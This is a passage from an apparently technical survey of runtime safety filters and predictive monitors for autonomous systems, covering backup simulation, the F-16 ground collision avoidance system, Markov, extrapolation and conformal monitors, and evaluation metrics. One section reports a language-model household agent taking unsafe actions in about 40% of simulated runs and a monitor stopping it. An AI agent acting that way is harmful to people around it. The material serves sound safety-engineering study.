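A filter can also work without a formula for the safe set. It predicts the state that the proposed action leads to, then simulates the backup controller from there. If the invariant holds throughout the simulation, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. If the model is right, this protects the system at every step, because the filter allows an action only when the backup can still keep the system safe afterwards.

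Hamilton and colleagues call filters that simulate the system implicit, and filters that check a stored safe set explicit. They judge explicit filters more efficient, since simulation takes time at every step. But implicit filters can be easier to build, because it is hard to write down a safe set that is not overly cautious.

The simulation also has to continue until the backup reaches a state that it can hold forever, which for a car means standing still. Otherwise it can miss a violation. For example, the car travelling at 10 m/s, 8 metres from the line, cannot stop in time. But a one-second simulation of full braking would find no violation, because the car covers only 7.5 metres in that time and is still moving at 5 m/s with half a metre left.

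The quality of the backup determines how restrictive the filter is. A car heading for a narrow post could steer around it, but a filter whose backup only brakes will block every action after which braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The filter then confines the car to a smaller set of states than the true safe set.

### Searching for a safe route

A model predictive safety filter searches among many possible action sequences instead of testing one fixed backup. In the version that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe, the filter chooses actions u₀, u₁, … so as to minimise

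w₀‖π(z₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖π(z₁) − u₁‖² + …

Here z₀, z₁, … are the predicted states, π(z) is the action that the policy would propose in state z, and the weights w set how much each correction counts. The sum measures how far the filter departs from the policy. The chosen sequence has to satisfy these constraints:

- It starts from the present state and follows the model.
- Around each predicted state, the filter keeps a set of all the states that the permitted model errors could produce. Every state in these sets must obey the invariant.
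- Every action must stay within the system's limits.
- After H steps, where H is the horizon, the whole set of possible states must lie inside a safe end set, where a known controller can keep the system for ever.

The filter carries out only the first action, then solves the problem again from the new state. If it found a safe sequence at the previous step, a safe sequence still exists, because the filter can follow the rest of the old one and then switch to the controller for the end set.

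For the car, the end set could be "standing still, not past the line". The car takes 2 seconds to stop from 10 m/s, so at ten steps a second the horizon must be at least 20 steps. With only 10 steps, the filter finds no acceptable sequence at that speed, even on an empty road. Because each sequence must finish in the end set, a short horizon makes this filter reject safe actions, whereas in plain backup simulation a short horizon lets dangerous actions through. A designer can use a shorter horizon by finding a larger end set.

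Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that these filters usually need more computation at run time than other safety filters but less beforehand. The search must finish before the next action is due, which is difficult for a fast system with a small computer.

### Switching or correcting

When a simplex filter judges an action unsafe, it switches to the backup controller. A minimal-correction filter instead substitutes the safe action closest to the one proposed, as model predictive filters and most barrier-function filters do. Oh and colleagues' definition of a perfect filter covers both types because it specifies when the filter intervenes but not which safe action it chooses.

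When the coasting car is again at 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, a simplex filter brakes at the full 5 m/s². Braking at about 2.5 m/s² is enough to keep the car in the safe set for the next tenth of a second, so a filter that minimises only the next correction brakes at that rate. The car is then at the edge of the safe set and has to brake fully from there on. A filter that accounts for several future corrections can start earlier and spread the braking out.

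Minimal correction interferes less with the task than a simplex filter does, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step and leaves a smaller margin for errors in the model. A simplex filter relies on a controller that engineers can test thoroughly on its own.

Both kinds can cause what Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering, in which the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them, so the system moves jerkily. Suppose a cautious engineer computed the safe set for braking at 4 m/s², but the car can actually brake at 5 m/s². The car is 13 metres from the line, moving at 10 m/s, and its policy always proposes to coast. A simplex filter brakes for two steps, until there is enough margin to coast. The car then coasts for one step, brakes for four, and coasts for one again. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure this jerkiness by how much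 the actions change from step to step, and they found that training the policy with the filter on reduced it.

### A filter in service on fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have carried a simplex-style filter since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Its invariant is that the aircraft never touches the terrain.

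The F-16's collision-avoidance system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It also uses the aircraft's performance to predict collisions, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. If a collision is imminent, the system acts at the last instant, rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

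Earlier systems on the F-16 only gave warnings. According to Amy Burns, a programme manager at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft had six of them and the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The systems also tended to warn too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. Burns's team concluded that a successful system had to be able to take control and had to be "nuisance free", meaning that it should not intervene when the pilot is already handling the situation. A system that acts only at the last instant meets the second requirement, because a competent pilot would already have pulled up by then.

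The published counts of saves differ slightly. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division repeated those figures as a minimum in December 2026, while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this type of accident, but that figure describes the system's capability rather than its record in service.

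Public evidence on unwanted interventions comes mostly from flight tests. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures by the autumn of 2010. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight so low that the aircraft kicked up dust from the desert floor, with no nuisance activations. No comparable public rate seems to exist for everyday service, so the fielded system's benefits are better documented than its false alarms. False alarms affect whether pilots accept the system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled the pilots' own, and on training that demonstrated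 the system's reliability.

Auto GCAS predicts and intervenes, but it neither learns nor trains the pilot. Engineers make any changes to its behaviour. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions adjustments after 2010 to the trajectory predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers, which widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance activations. The saves are therefore evidence for combining prediction with automatic control, but they provide no evidence about learning from warnings.

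Collisions with terrain are also unusually easy to predict, because terrain doesn't move and can be mapped in advance. A related system adds protection against collisions between aircraft, in which the Air Force had been losing about one F-16 a year on average. AFRL reported that the algorithms had passed flight tests in 2017 but that the system still could not enter service. Aircraft needed a fast, encrypted data link to share their positions and speeds, and no suitable one was available. Ground collision avoidance has meanwhile spread to the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

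### A standard for run time assurance

ASTM International, a standards organisation, covers this kind of design in F3269, which defines an architecture for run time assurance. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, bases a monitor for a simulated self-taxiing aircraft on the November 2021 edition. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. The monitor checks the network's outputs and other signals, typically once or ten times a second. When it detects a serious violation, a switch disconnects the network and hands over to a fallback, which may be a simpler way of estimating position or a procedure that stops the aircraft and contacts a remote operator.

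The monitor needs a limit on the distance from the centre line. If the limit is too tight, almost every run triggers an alarm, and if it is too loose, the aircraft can leave the runway before the alarm comes. He and colleagues had no formula like v²/(2a) for a network that misreads camera images, so they simulated many runs from different starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. Aircraft that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right, which suggested a weakness in the training data, the camera's position or the controller.

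## Predicting violations from recorded data

Many autonomous systems, like the taxiing aircraft, have no exact model. Others have one, but checking it takes longer than the system can wait. In both cases, a monitor can use recorded runs instead. It can estimate how often one situation leads to another, extrapolate from the latest measurements, or use a neural network trained on labelled examples. All of these predictions contain errors, so the monitor also needs an estimate of how large the errors are.

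### Markov models

A Markov model describes a system as a finite set of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another in a single step. It assumes these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Engineers can estimate the probabilities by counting moves in recorded runs, known as traces. Suppose a driverless car was close to the vehicle ahead at 200 moments in its traces. One step later, it was still close in 140 cases, had dropped back in 40 and had collided in 20. The estimated probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%. Suppose also that when the car is far from the vehicle ahead, it stays far with probability 90% and gets close with probability 10%.

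The risk of a collision within h steps follows from the risk within h − 1 steps:

Rₕ(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′) × Rₕ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The risk is always 1 in the collision state, and R₀ is 0 in every other state.

| Steps ahead | Risk when far | Risk when close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 22.1% |

If the alarm threshold is a 15% risk within three steps, the monitor warns whenever the car is close.

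Sensors are noisy, so the monitor often cannot determine which state the system is in. A hidden Markov model adds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor then keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it with each reading. Suppose the sensor reads "close" 80% of the time when the car is close and 10% of the time when it is far, and the belief in "close" starts at 10%. One "close" reading raises the belief to 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%. Weighted by this belief, the risk of a violation within three steps is 11.8%, which is below the threshold. A second "close" reading raises the belief to 84% and the risk to 19%, which triggers the alarm. Waiting for the second reading avoids some false alarms but shortens the warning by one step.

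*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) does most of this calculation in advance. Its example has two water tanks that must neither run dry nor overflow, with noisy sensors and a supply that can fill only one tank at a time. A model checker calculated the probability of staying safe for ten steps from each of 51,005 combinations of water levels and control commands, which took about 24 hours on a server. While the system runs, the monitor only looks up these values and weights them by the estimated probability of each state.

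The tests covered 500 simulated runs, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the belief-based monitor rated the safe one as safer 87% of the time. A version that used only the single best estimate of the water levels did so 83% of the time, and a version with access to the true levels did no better than the belief-based one. The belief-based monitor's probabilities were off by 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for the single-estimate version.

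### When the traces contain too few examples

A count is a poor estimate for a move that the traces rarely contain. If the system visited a dangerous state only twice and happened to escape both times, the estimated probability of an accident there is zero. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, therefore replace each probability with an interval that narrows as data accumulate. Suppose an interval starts at 1% to 99% and this starting guess weighs as much as ten observations. After N visits to a state, k of which led to an accident, the new bounds are:

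lower = (10 × 0.01 + k) / (10 + N)

upper = (10 × 0.99 + k) / (10 + N)

After two visits without an accident, the interval runs from 0.8% to 82.5%. After 990 visits with 99 accidents, it runs from 9.9% to 10.9%. The monitor considers every model that fits within the intervals and outputs the highest risk among them, so it treats the barely explored state as dangerous. The learning procedure also collects extra runs around traces whose highest and lowest possible risks are far apart.

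If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the monitor's estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities and the same sensor readings. The intervals converge on the true probabilities as the data grow, but with limited data a true probability can fall outside its interval.

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems, such as an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. In a problem with two robots that could collide, a plain Markov monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the test traces, though usually by little. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The plain monitor's underestimates were more serious in a problem designed to include rarely visited regions, where it rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval monitor was also more accurate than two monitors that learned from data without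 a Markov model, one based on regression and the other on a neural network with conformal prediction. The researchers attribute the neural monitor's poor results to its design, which assumes a system without randomness.

The interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate on one of the robot problems, compared with 1.8 for the plain Markov monitor and 0.003 for regression. Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second, but large models remain difficult. On a landing problem with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The interval monitor also underestimated some risks in a simulated board game when the researchers withheld part of the state from the learner.

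### Monitoring a language-model agent

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard* (renamed ProbGuard in a 2026 revision), use Markov models to monitor agents whose actions a language model chooses. In their introductory example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. Neither putting the fork in nor switching the microwave on is dangerous by itself. The monitor tracks whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on, and estimates the probabilities of moving between these combinations from past runs. At the start of a task, the estimated probability of ever reaching the unsafe combination is 4%. Once the fork is inside, it rises to 34%. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes at that point, two steps before the unsafe combination would occur.

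The method adds one imaginary observation of every physically possible move so that none has an estimated probability of zero. If four moves are possible from a state and one of them never occurred in 30 visits, its estimated probability is 1/34, or about 3%.

Wang and Sun tested the method on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of tasks. Having the monitor stop the agent whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping it gave 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% completed tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 50% was worse on both measures, with 21.4% unsafe runs and 41.1% completed tasks. However, the agent can ignore a warning,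 so warnings cannot enforce the invariant.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor always warned beforehand. The table shows the lead time, or the time from the first correct warning to the violation, with the monitor set to warn when the probability of staying safe falls below 30%, 50% or 70%.

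| Rule broken | Lead time at 30% (s) | At 50% (s) | At 70% (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
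| *False-alarm rate on safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The paper's abstract highlights the longest lead time, 38.66 seconds. But at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so early alarms are to be expected. At the only threshold without false alarms, lead times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The monitor needs about 0.1 seconds per calculation in this system, so the shortest of these warnings would be useless.

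REDriver is an older monitor based on robustness. In three scenarios, REDriver at its most sensitive setting warned earlier than the version of Pro2Guard that raised no false alarms. It warned later in two scenarios and at the same time in two others. Wang and Sun do not give REDriver's false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say which monitor is better.

The researchers learned each model from only 30 traces. They calculated that, for driving, they would need between 185 and 1,016 traces for the estimated risk to be within 10 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen conditions captured everything relevant to the future. For example, if the model records whether a vehicle is ahead but not whether it is braking, more traces will not correct the estimate.

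### Extrapolating from recent measurements

A monitor can also predict future states without a library of past runs, by extending the current motion. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) treats the system and its controller as a black box, so the monitor has only the measured states. The monitor estimates speed from the last two measurements and the change in speed from the last three. It then fits a polynomial in time and uses it to calculate the next states.

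Suppose a car's distance from a wall was 23, 16 and 11 metres at three successive seconds. The car covered 7 metres in the first interval and 5 in the second. At a constant 5 metres per second, the next distances would be 6, 1 and −4 metres, so a monitor that extrapolates only the speed predicts a collision. With the slowdown included, the distance after n more seconds is

11 − 5n + n²

This gives 7, 5 and 5 metres, so the monitor raises no alarm. But the formula is only reliable for a short time ahead. For the fourth second it gives 7 metres, as if the car were reversing, although a braking car would stand still.

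Henzinger and colleagues compared their method with time to collision, a common measure in autonomous driving that assumes constant velocity. They tested both on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay at least half a metre from the edge of the track. Some of the car's controllers followed a planned path, while others steered towards the widest gap, which made the motion less smooth. In the table, the first number in each pair is for their method and the second is for time to collision.

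| Controller and prediction horizon | Unsafe steps with a warning | Safe steps without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 99.9% / 95.4% | 98.6% / 95.8% |
| Widest gap, 0.5 s | 99.3% / 80.8% | 94.6% / 98.2% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 99.1% / 87.0% | 90.1% / 76.4% |
| Widest gap, 1 s | 99.7% / 91.1% | 73.8% / 80.2% |

The new method was better in every respect on the smooth controllers. On the jerkier ones, it missed fewer violations but raised more false alarms, and almost two thirds of its warnings were false with a one-second horizon. Its main advantages are that it needs no training and takes one or two milliseconds per prediction.

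Time to collision is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because it extrapolates in the same way but ignores changes in speed. The paper does not compare extrapolation with learned predictors. It derives a limit on the prediction error, but calculating that limit requires knowing how sharply the motion can change, which an engineer usually doesn't know about a black box. Extrapolation also cannot predict a decision that the controller has not yet begun to carry out, such as a turn at the next junction.

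### Training a network on a checker's verdicts

Sometimes an accurate checker exists but is too slow to use while the system runs. In neural predictive monitoring, engineers use the checker to label examples beforehand:

1. They sample many states that the system is likely to visit.
2. For each state, the checker determines whether a violation can follow within a fixed time.
3. They train a neural network to predict the checker's verdict from the state.
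4. While the system runs, the network classifies each new state, which takes far less time than running the checker.

If a system's present state fully determines its future, one simulation is enough to check each state. If several futures are possible, the checker has to cover all of them, and many tools that do this sometimes return "unknown". In their tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues count "unknown" as unsafe, so some of the checker's conservatism carries over to the network.

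The network's accuracy also depends on which states the engineers sampled. A network that is very accurate on average can still fail in states they rarely sampled. Errors are especially likely near the edge of the safe set, where two almost identical states can have opposite labels.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extended the method from complete states to incomplete and noisy measurements. One measurement is usually not enough, because a single distance, for example, contains no information about speed. Their monitor therefore uses a sequence of recent measurements. They compared an end-to-end network, which predicts the verdict directly from the measurements, with a two-step design, in which one network reconstructs the states and another classifies them. Finally, they trained the two networks of the second design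 together so that the classifier could adapt to the reconstruction's typical errors.

Accuracy was above 99% on most of the six simulated systems, and the two-step design tended to do better. But at 99% accuracy, a monitor that outputs ten verdicts a second still makes one error every ten seconds on average. The researchers therefore added a rule that rejects a prediction when the network's uncertainty is too high. This rule caught nearly all the errors on most of the systems. A cautious system can treat a rejected prediction as a warning, and the rejected cases are also useful as new training examples for the monitor.

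### Conformal prediction

The rejection rule and many other error estimates in this field use conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin for new predictions. Suppose a monitor predicts how close a car will come to an obstacle during the next few seconds. An engineer who wants the prediction to be too optimistic by more than the margin in at most 5% of cases can proceed as follows:

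1. Collect 99 runs that played no part in training the predictor. In each run, subtract the actual smallest distance from the predicted one. A large positive error means that the car came much closer than predicted.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Consider the next run, whose error is still unknown. Together with the recorded errors, it makes 100. If all orders of these 100 errors are equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
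4. The probability that the new error is among the 95 smallest of the 100 is therefore 95%. This is the case exactly when it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error, leaving ties aside.
5. Use that 95th smallest error as the margin.

If the 95th smallest error is 2.2 metres and the monitor predicts a distance of 3.0 metres, the lower bound is 0.8 metres, so the monitor raises no alarm. If it predicts 2.0 metres, the lower bound is −0.2 metres, so it raises an alarm even though the car may well pass safely. In general, with K recorded errors and an error level δ, the margin is the rth smallest error, where r is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. At a 5% level, this requires at least 19 errors. With fewer, r is greater than K, so no finite margin gives the guarantee.

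The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor has larger errors, which widen the margin and cause more false alarms.

For a network that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the error can be a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The monitor tries each label for a new state and discards any label whose error would be unusually large compared with the recorded errors. If only "safe" remains, the monitor can accept that label. If both labels or neither remain, the prediction is uncertain.

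The important assumption, made in step 3, is that the runs are exchangeable, which means that reordering them, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single run are not, because the state at one moment resembles the state a tenth of a second earlier. In their 2021 tests of six systems, Cairoli and colleagues found that error rates stayed close to the chosen level even on such sequences, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

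The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Suppose 90% of runs take place on dry roads, where the margin fails 1% of the time, and 10% on wet roads, where it fails 41% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, as guaranteed, but a driver on a wet road gets little protection. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of recorded errors, so one particular set of 99 may produce a margin that fails in 3% of future runs, or in 8%.

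A monitor with a failure rate of at most 5% over all runs can still miss every violation. If only 3% of runs end in a violation, a monitor that never raises an alarm fails in only 3% of runs. To guarantee that the monitor detects most violations, engineers have to calibrate it on runs that ended in a violation.

### Applying it to temporal logic

The same method works for properties in signal temporal logic. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues combine the observed part of a run with a prediction of the rest. They then use the prediction errors on earlier runs to calculate a lower bound on the robustness of the whole run. If this bound is positive, the run satisfies the property with at least the chosen probability.

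There are two ways to calculate the bound. The more accurate one records the error in the final robustness value, so it needs only one margin. The other puts a margin around each condition in the formula and combines the results. For a car that has to keep its distance and stay in its lane, the second method shows an engineer which requirement is at risk.

Both methods still assume that the deployed system behaves like the recorded one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated F-16 that has to stay above 60 feet. They record 2,000 runs in which random noise of about 3 feet affects the altitude, but the noise in the deployed system is about 3.5 feet. The extra noise affects an invariant more than a single reading, because an invariant must hold at every reading. If the aircraft is flying level, a margin that covers 80% of single readings in the recorded system covers about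 76% in the deployed one, while a margin wide enough to cover all of 100 readings in 80% of recorded runs would do so in only about 48% of deployed runs.

Their solution is to widen the margin to allow for a limited change. One way to measure the change is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With 99 errors and a 5% level, their formula leads to these margins:

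| Largest allowed change | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 95th smallest error |
| 2 percentage points | 97th smallest error |
| 4 percentage points | Largest error |
| 5 percentage points | No finite margin |

If the change reaches 5 percentage points, collecting more errors does not help, because the change could consist entirely of new cases with enormous errors, which would use up the permitted failure rate. An engineer can tolerate a larger change only by permitting a higher failure rate.

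The engineer also has to know the limit on how large the change may be. In a follow-up on drone swarms, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this limit is often not known exactly, and that it then works as a setting for making the monitor more cautious. In one of their examples, a drone deliberately departs from the swarm's normal behaviour. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably estimate the size of such a change in advance. Retraining the policy also changes the conditions, which is a particular problem for systems that learn from their monitor's warnings.

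### Several possible futures

A single robustness interval is not very informative when the system could do quite different things. Suppose a car at a junction can turn left, turn right or go straight on. Turning left would give a robustness between 2 and 3 metres and turning right between 1.5 and 2.5, but going straight on would break the rule, with a robustness between −1.5 and −0.5. An interval covering all three would run from −1.5 to 3 metres, and an operator could not tell from it that only going straight on would break the rule.

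*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that calculates a separate interval of robustness values for each type of behaviour, or mode. The monitor uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates examples by gradually removing random noise, to produce many possible continuations from the current state. A classifier sorts these by mode, and the monitor calculates the range of robustness values in each. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows each range according to the errors in recorded runs of the same mode.

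Calibrating each mode separately also addresses part of the problem with averages, because the target then applies to each mode. If only 4% of cars go straight on, a single interval could be wrong for all of them and still meet a 95% target. In four simulated case studies, including navigation around obstacles and a crossroads with several vehicles, the intervals were considerably narrower than those of methods that ignore modes.

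Calibrating each mode separately takes more data, because each mode needs its own recorded runs, at least 19 at a 5% error level. Rare manoeuvres are the hardest to record. The guarantee is still an average within each mode, so the error rate could differ between left turns in dry and wet weather. The intervals are most useful to a system that can choose between the modes, because a system that only watches another driver must also estimate which mode the driver will choose.

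### A case study in flight testing

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown, so they need to know when to abort. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for this purpose and tested it in simulation. In the manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity. Each simulated aircraft responds somewhat differently, and the monitor has no access to its exact parameters.

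The researchers simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones, along with a number of safe ones. From three readings taken 0.05 seconds apart, the monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares this prediction with predictions from the recorded flights and calculates a score:

score = squared distance to the nearest unsafe example − squared distance to the nearest safe example

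A low score means that the situation resembles the lead-up to a violation. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from the scores of the 50 unsafe flights. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score (51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up). Because the threshold comes only from unsafe flights, the 10% limit applies to the share of violations that the monitor fails to warn of in time, which is what a pilot cares about. The monitor can also show the pilot a continuous risk value.

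The researchers built the monitor ten times from different sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 further flights. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. At the same limit, the monitor raised fewer false alarms than both a simple rule based on the current sideways acceleration and versions of the monitor without the prediction step. A rule that applied the known acceleration limit directly to the predicted state was the only alternative that did better, so comparing examples may be unnecessary when engineers can write down the invariant. The example-based score is meant for cases where they cannot, such as when only an expert reviewing the flight afterwards can judge whether it was safe, but this experiment did not include such a case.

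A quarter of a second is also very little time for a human pilot, who needs about that long just to react to a visual signal. An automatic recovery system could make better use of the warning. Either way, collecting 50 unsafe flights in a real aircraft would be too dangerous, so the data must come from a simulator, and the guarantee covers real flights only if they resemble the simulated ones.

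## Measuring how well a monitor predicts

The flight-test monitor kept missed violations below the chosen limit, but its warnings left a human pilot almost no time to react. No single metric measures both missed violations and warning time, so an evaluation has to report several.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 episodes, or complete runs, and 1% of them end in a violation if nobody intervenes. The monitor flags 95% of the unsafe episodes and 5% of the safe ones.

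| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 95 | 5 |
| Safe episodes | 495 | 9,405 |

The 5 unsafe episodes without a warning are missed violations, and the 495 safe episodes with a warning are false alarms. Recall, the share of violations caught, is 95%. The false-alarm rate, the share of safe episodes that trigger a warning, is 5%. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 95 / (95 + 495), or about 16%.

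A monitor can score well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. For example, it can get perfect recall by always warning, or avoid all false alarms by never warning. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) treats missed violations as the main safety measure, but also records how often the system rejects actions, because a robot that never moves would otherwise look ideal.

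Precision depends on the share p of episodes that are unsafe as well as on the monitor:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

The same monitor would have a precision of 68% if 10% of episodes were unsafe, but only 1.9% if 0.1% were. Precision measured on a test set full of violations can therefore be misleading. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested a Markov monitor for software agents on 72 recorded runs, 38 of which contained a violation. The monitor caught 36 of these, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. Its precision was 90%, but would fall to about 7.5% if only 1% of runs were unsafe.

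If every warning in the 10,000 episodes carries a penalty, 495 of the 590 penalties go to episodes that would have ended safely. The signal can still be useful because a learning algorithm compares actions, and an unsafe episode is 19 times as likely to receive a penalty as a safe one. If the false alarms are spread evenly across safe behaviour, the policy can still learn to avoid unsafe actions, although the noise slows learning.

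But a monitor's errors may well cluster. Suppose the car overtakes in 5% of the safe episodes, and the monitor flags exactly those. All 495 false alarms then fall on safe overtaking. The policy is penalized for this even more reliably than for driving into a collision, so it learns not to overtake. The ratio of false to true alarms also rises as the policy improves. Once only 0.1% of episodes are unsafe, there are about 53 false alarms for every true one.

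### Warnings that come in time

The car in the earlier examples needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and it covers that distance in one second if it coasts. A warning 0.9 seconds before impact is correct and raises the monitor's recall, but it comes too late to prevent the collision. A useful test therefore also counts the warnings that arrive early enough for the backup controller to act. Average lead time is not enough, because a few very early warnings can raise the average even when many others come too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every condition a monitor checks.

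Computing a prediction uses up some of the lead time, and how much is acceptable depends on the system. The robot-arm monitor in *Foresight* (2026) uses a large network that predicts how the scene will change, and takes 184 milliseconds per decision. A small detector that reads features the policy has already computed takes 0.08 milliseconds. The slower monitor may suit an arm that plans 16 control steps at a time, but not a car that decides every 100 milliseconds.

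The slowest decisions matter more than the average. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, measures the time within which 99.9% of decisions finish. At ten decisions a second, about one decision every 100 seconds takes longer than that. In the simulations of *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), the car repeated its last command whenever the driving model missed a deadline. With one model, the car never left the start, and with another, it kept driving and collided. Designers of a safety filter must also decide whether to let the unchecked action through or make the car brake when a check is late.

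### Predicting unsafe episodes from an agent's own estimates

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor for agents trained by Q-learning; a journal published the study in 2025. The monitor reads only the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each available action. It relies on similar patterns of Q-values preceding similar accidents, and works as follows:

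1. It divides each Q-value by a constant and rounds up. Situations with the same results count as one abstract state. If the constant is 0.2, the Q-values 0.31 and 0.75 become 2 and 4, and so do 0.38 and 0.62. On a highway-driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136.
2. For each recorded episode, it lists the abstract states that the agent visited and labels the episode safe or unsafe.
3. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from the list.
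4. While the agent runs, it updates the list at every step and averages the trees' predictions. It warns when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around this average reaches 50%.

The researchers tested the monitor on three simulated tasks, using 1,000 new episodes of each. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a cart that must stay near the centre of its track. In the second, an underpowered car must climb out of a valley without crossing the left border. In the third, a car must avoid collisions on a three-lane highway. The precision figures below are calculated from the counts.

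| Task | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Average lead time (steps) | Shortest lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104.5 | 67 |
| Car in a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74 | 57 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3 | 1 |

The first two results are very good, although a monitor that caught 99 out of 99 violations could still miss up to 3% in the long run. On the highway, the most realistic task, more than half the warnings were false and almost a third of the collisions happened without a warning.

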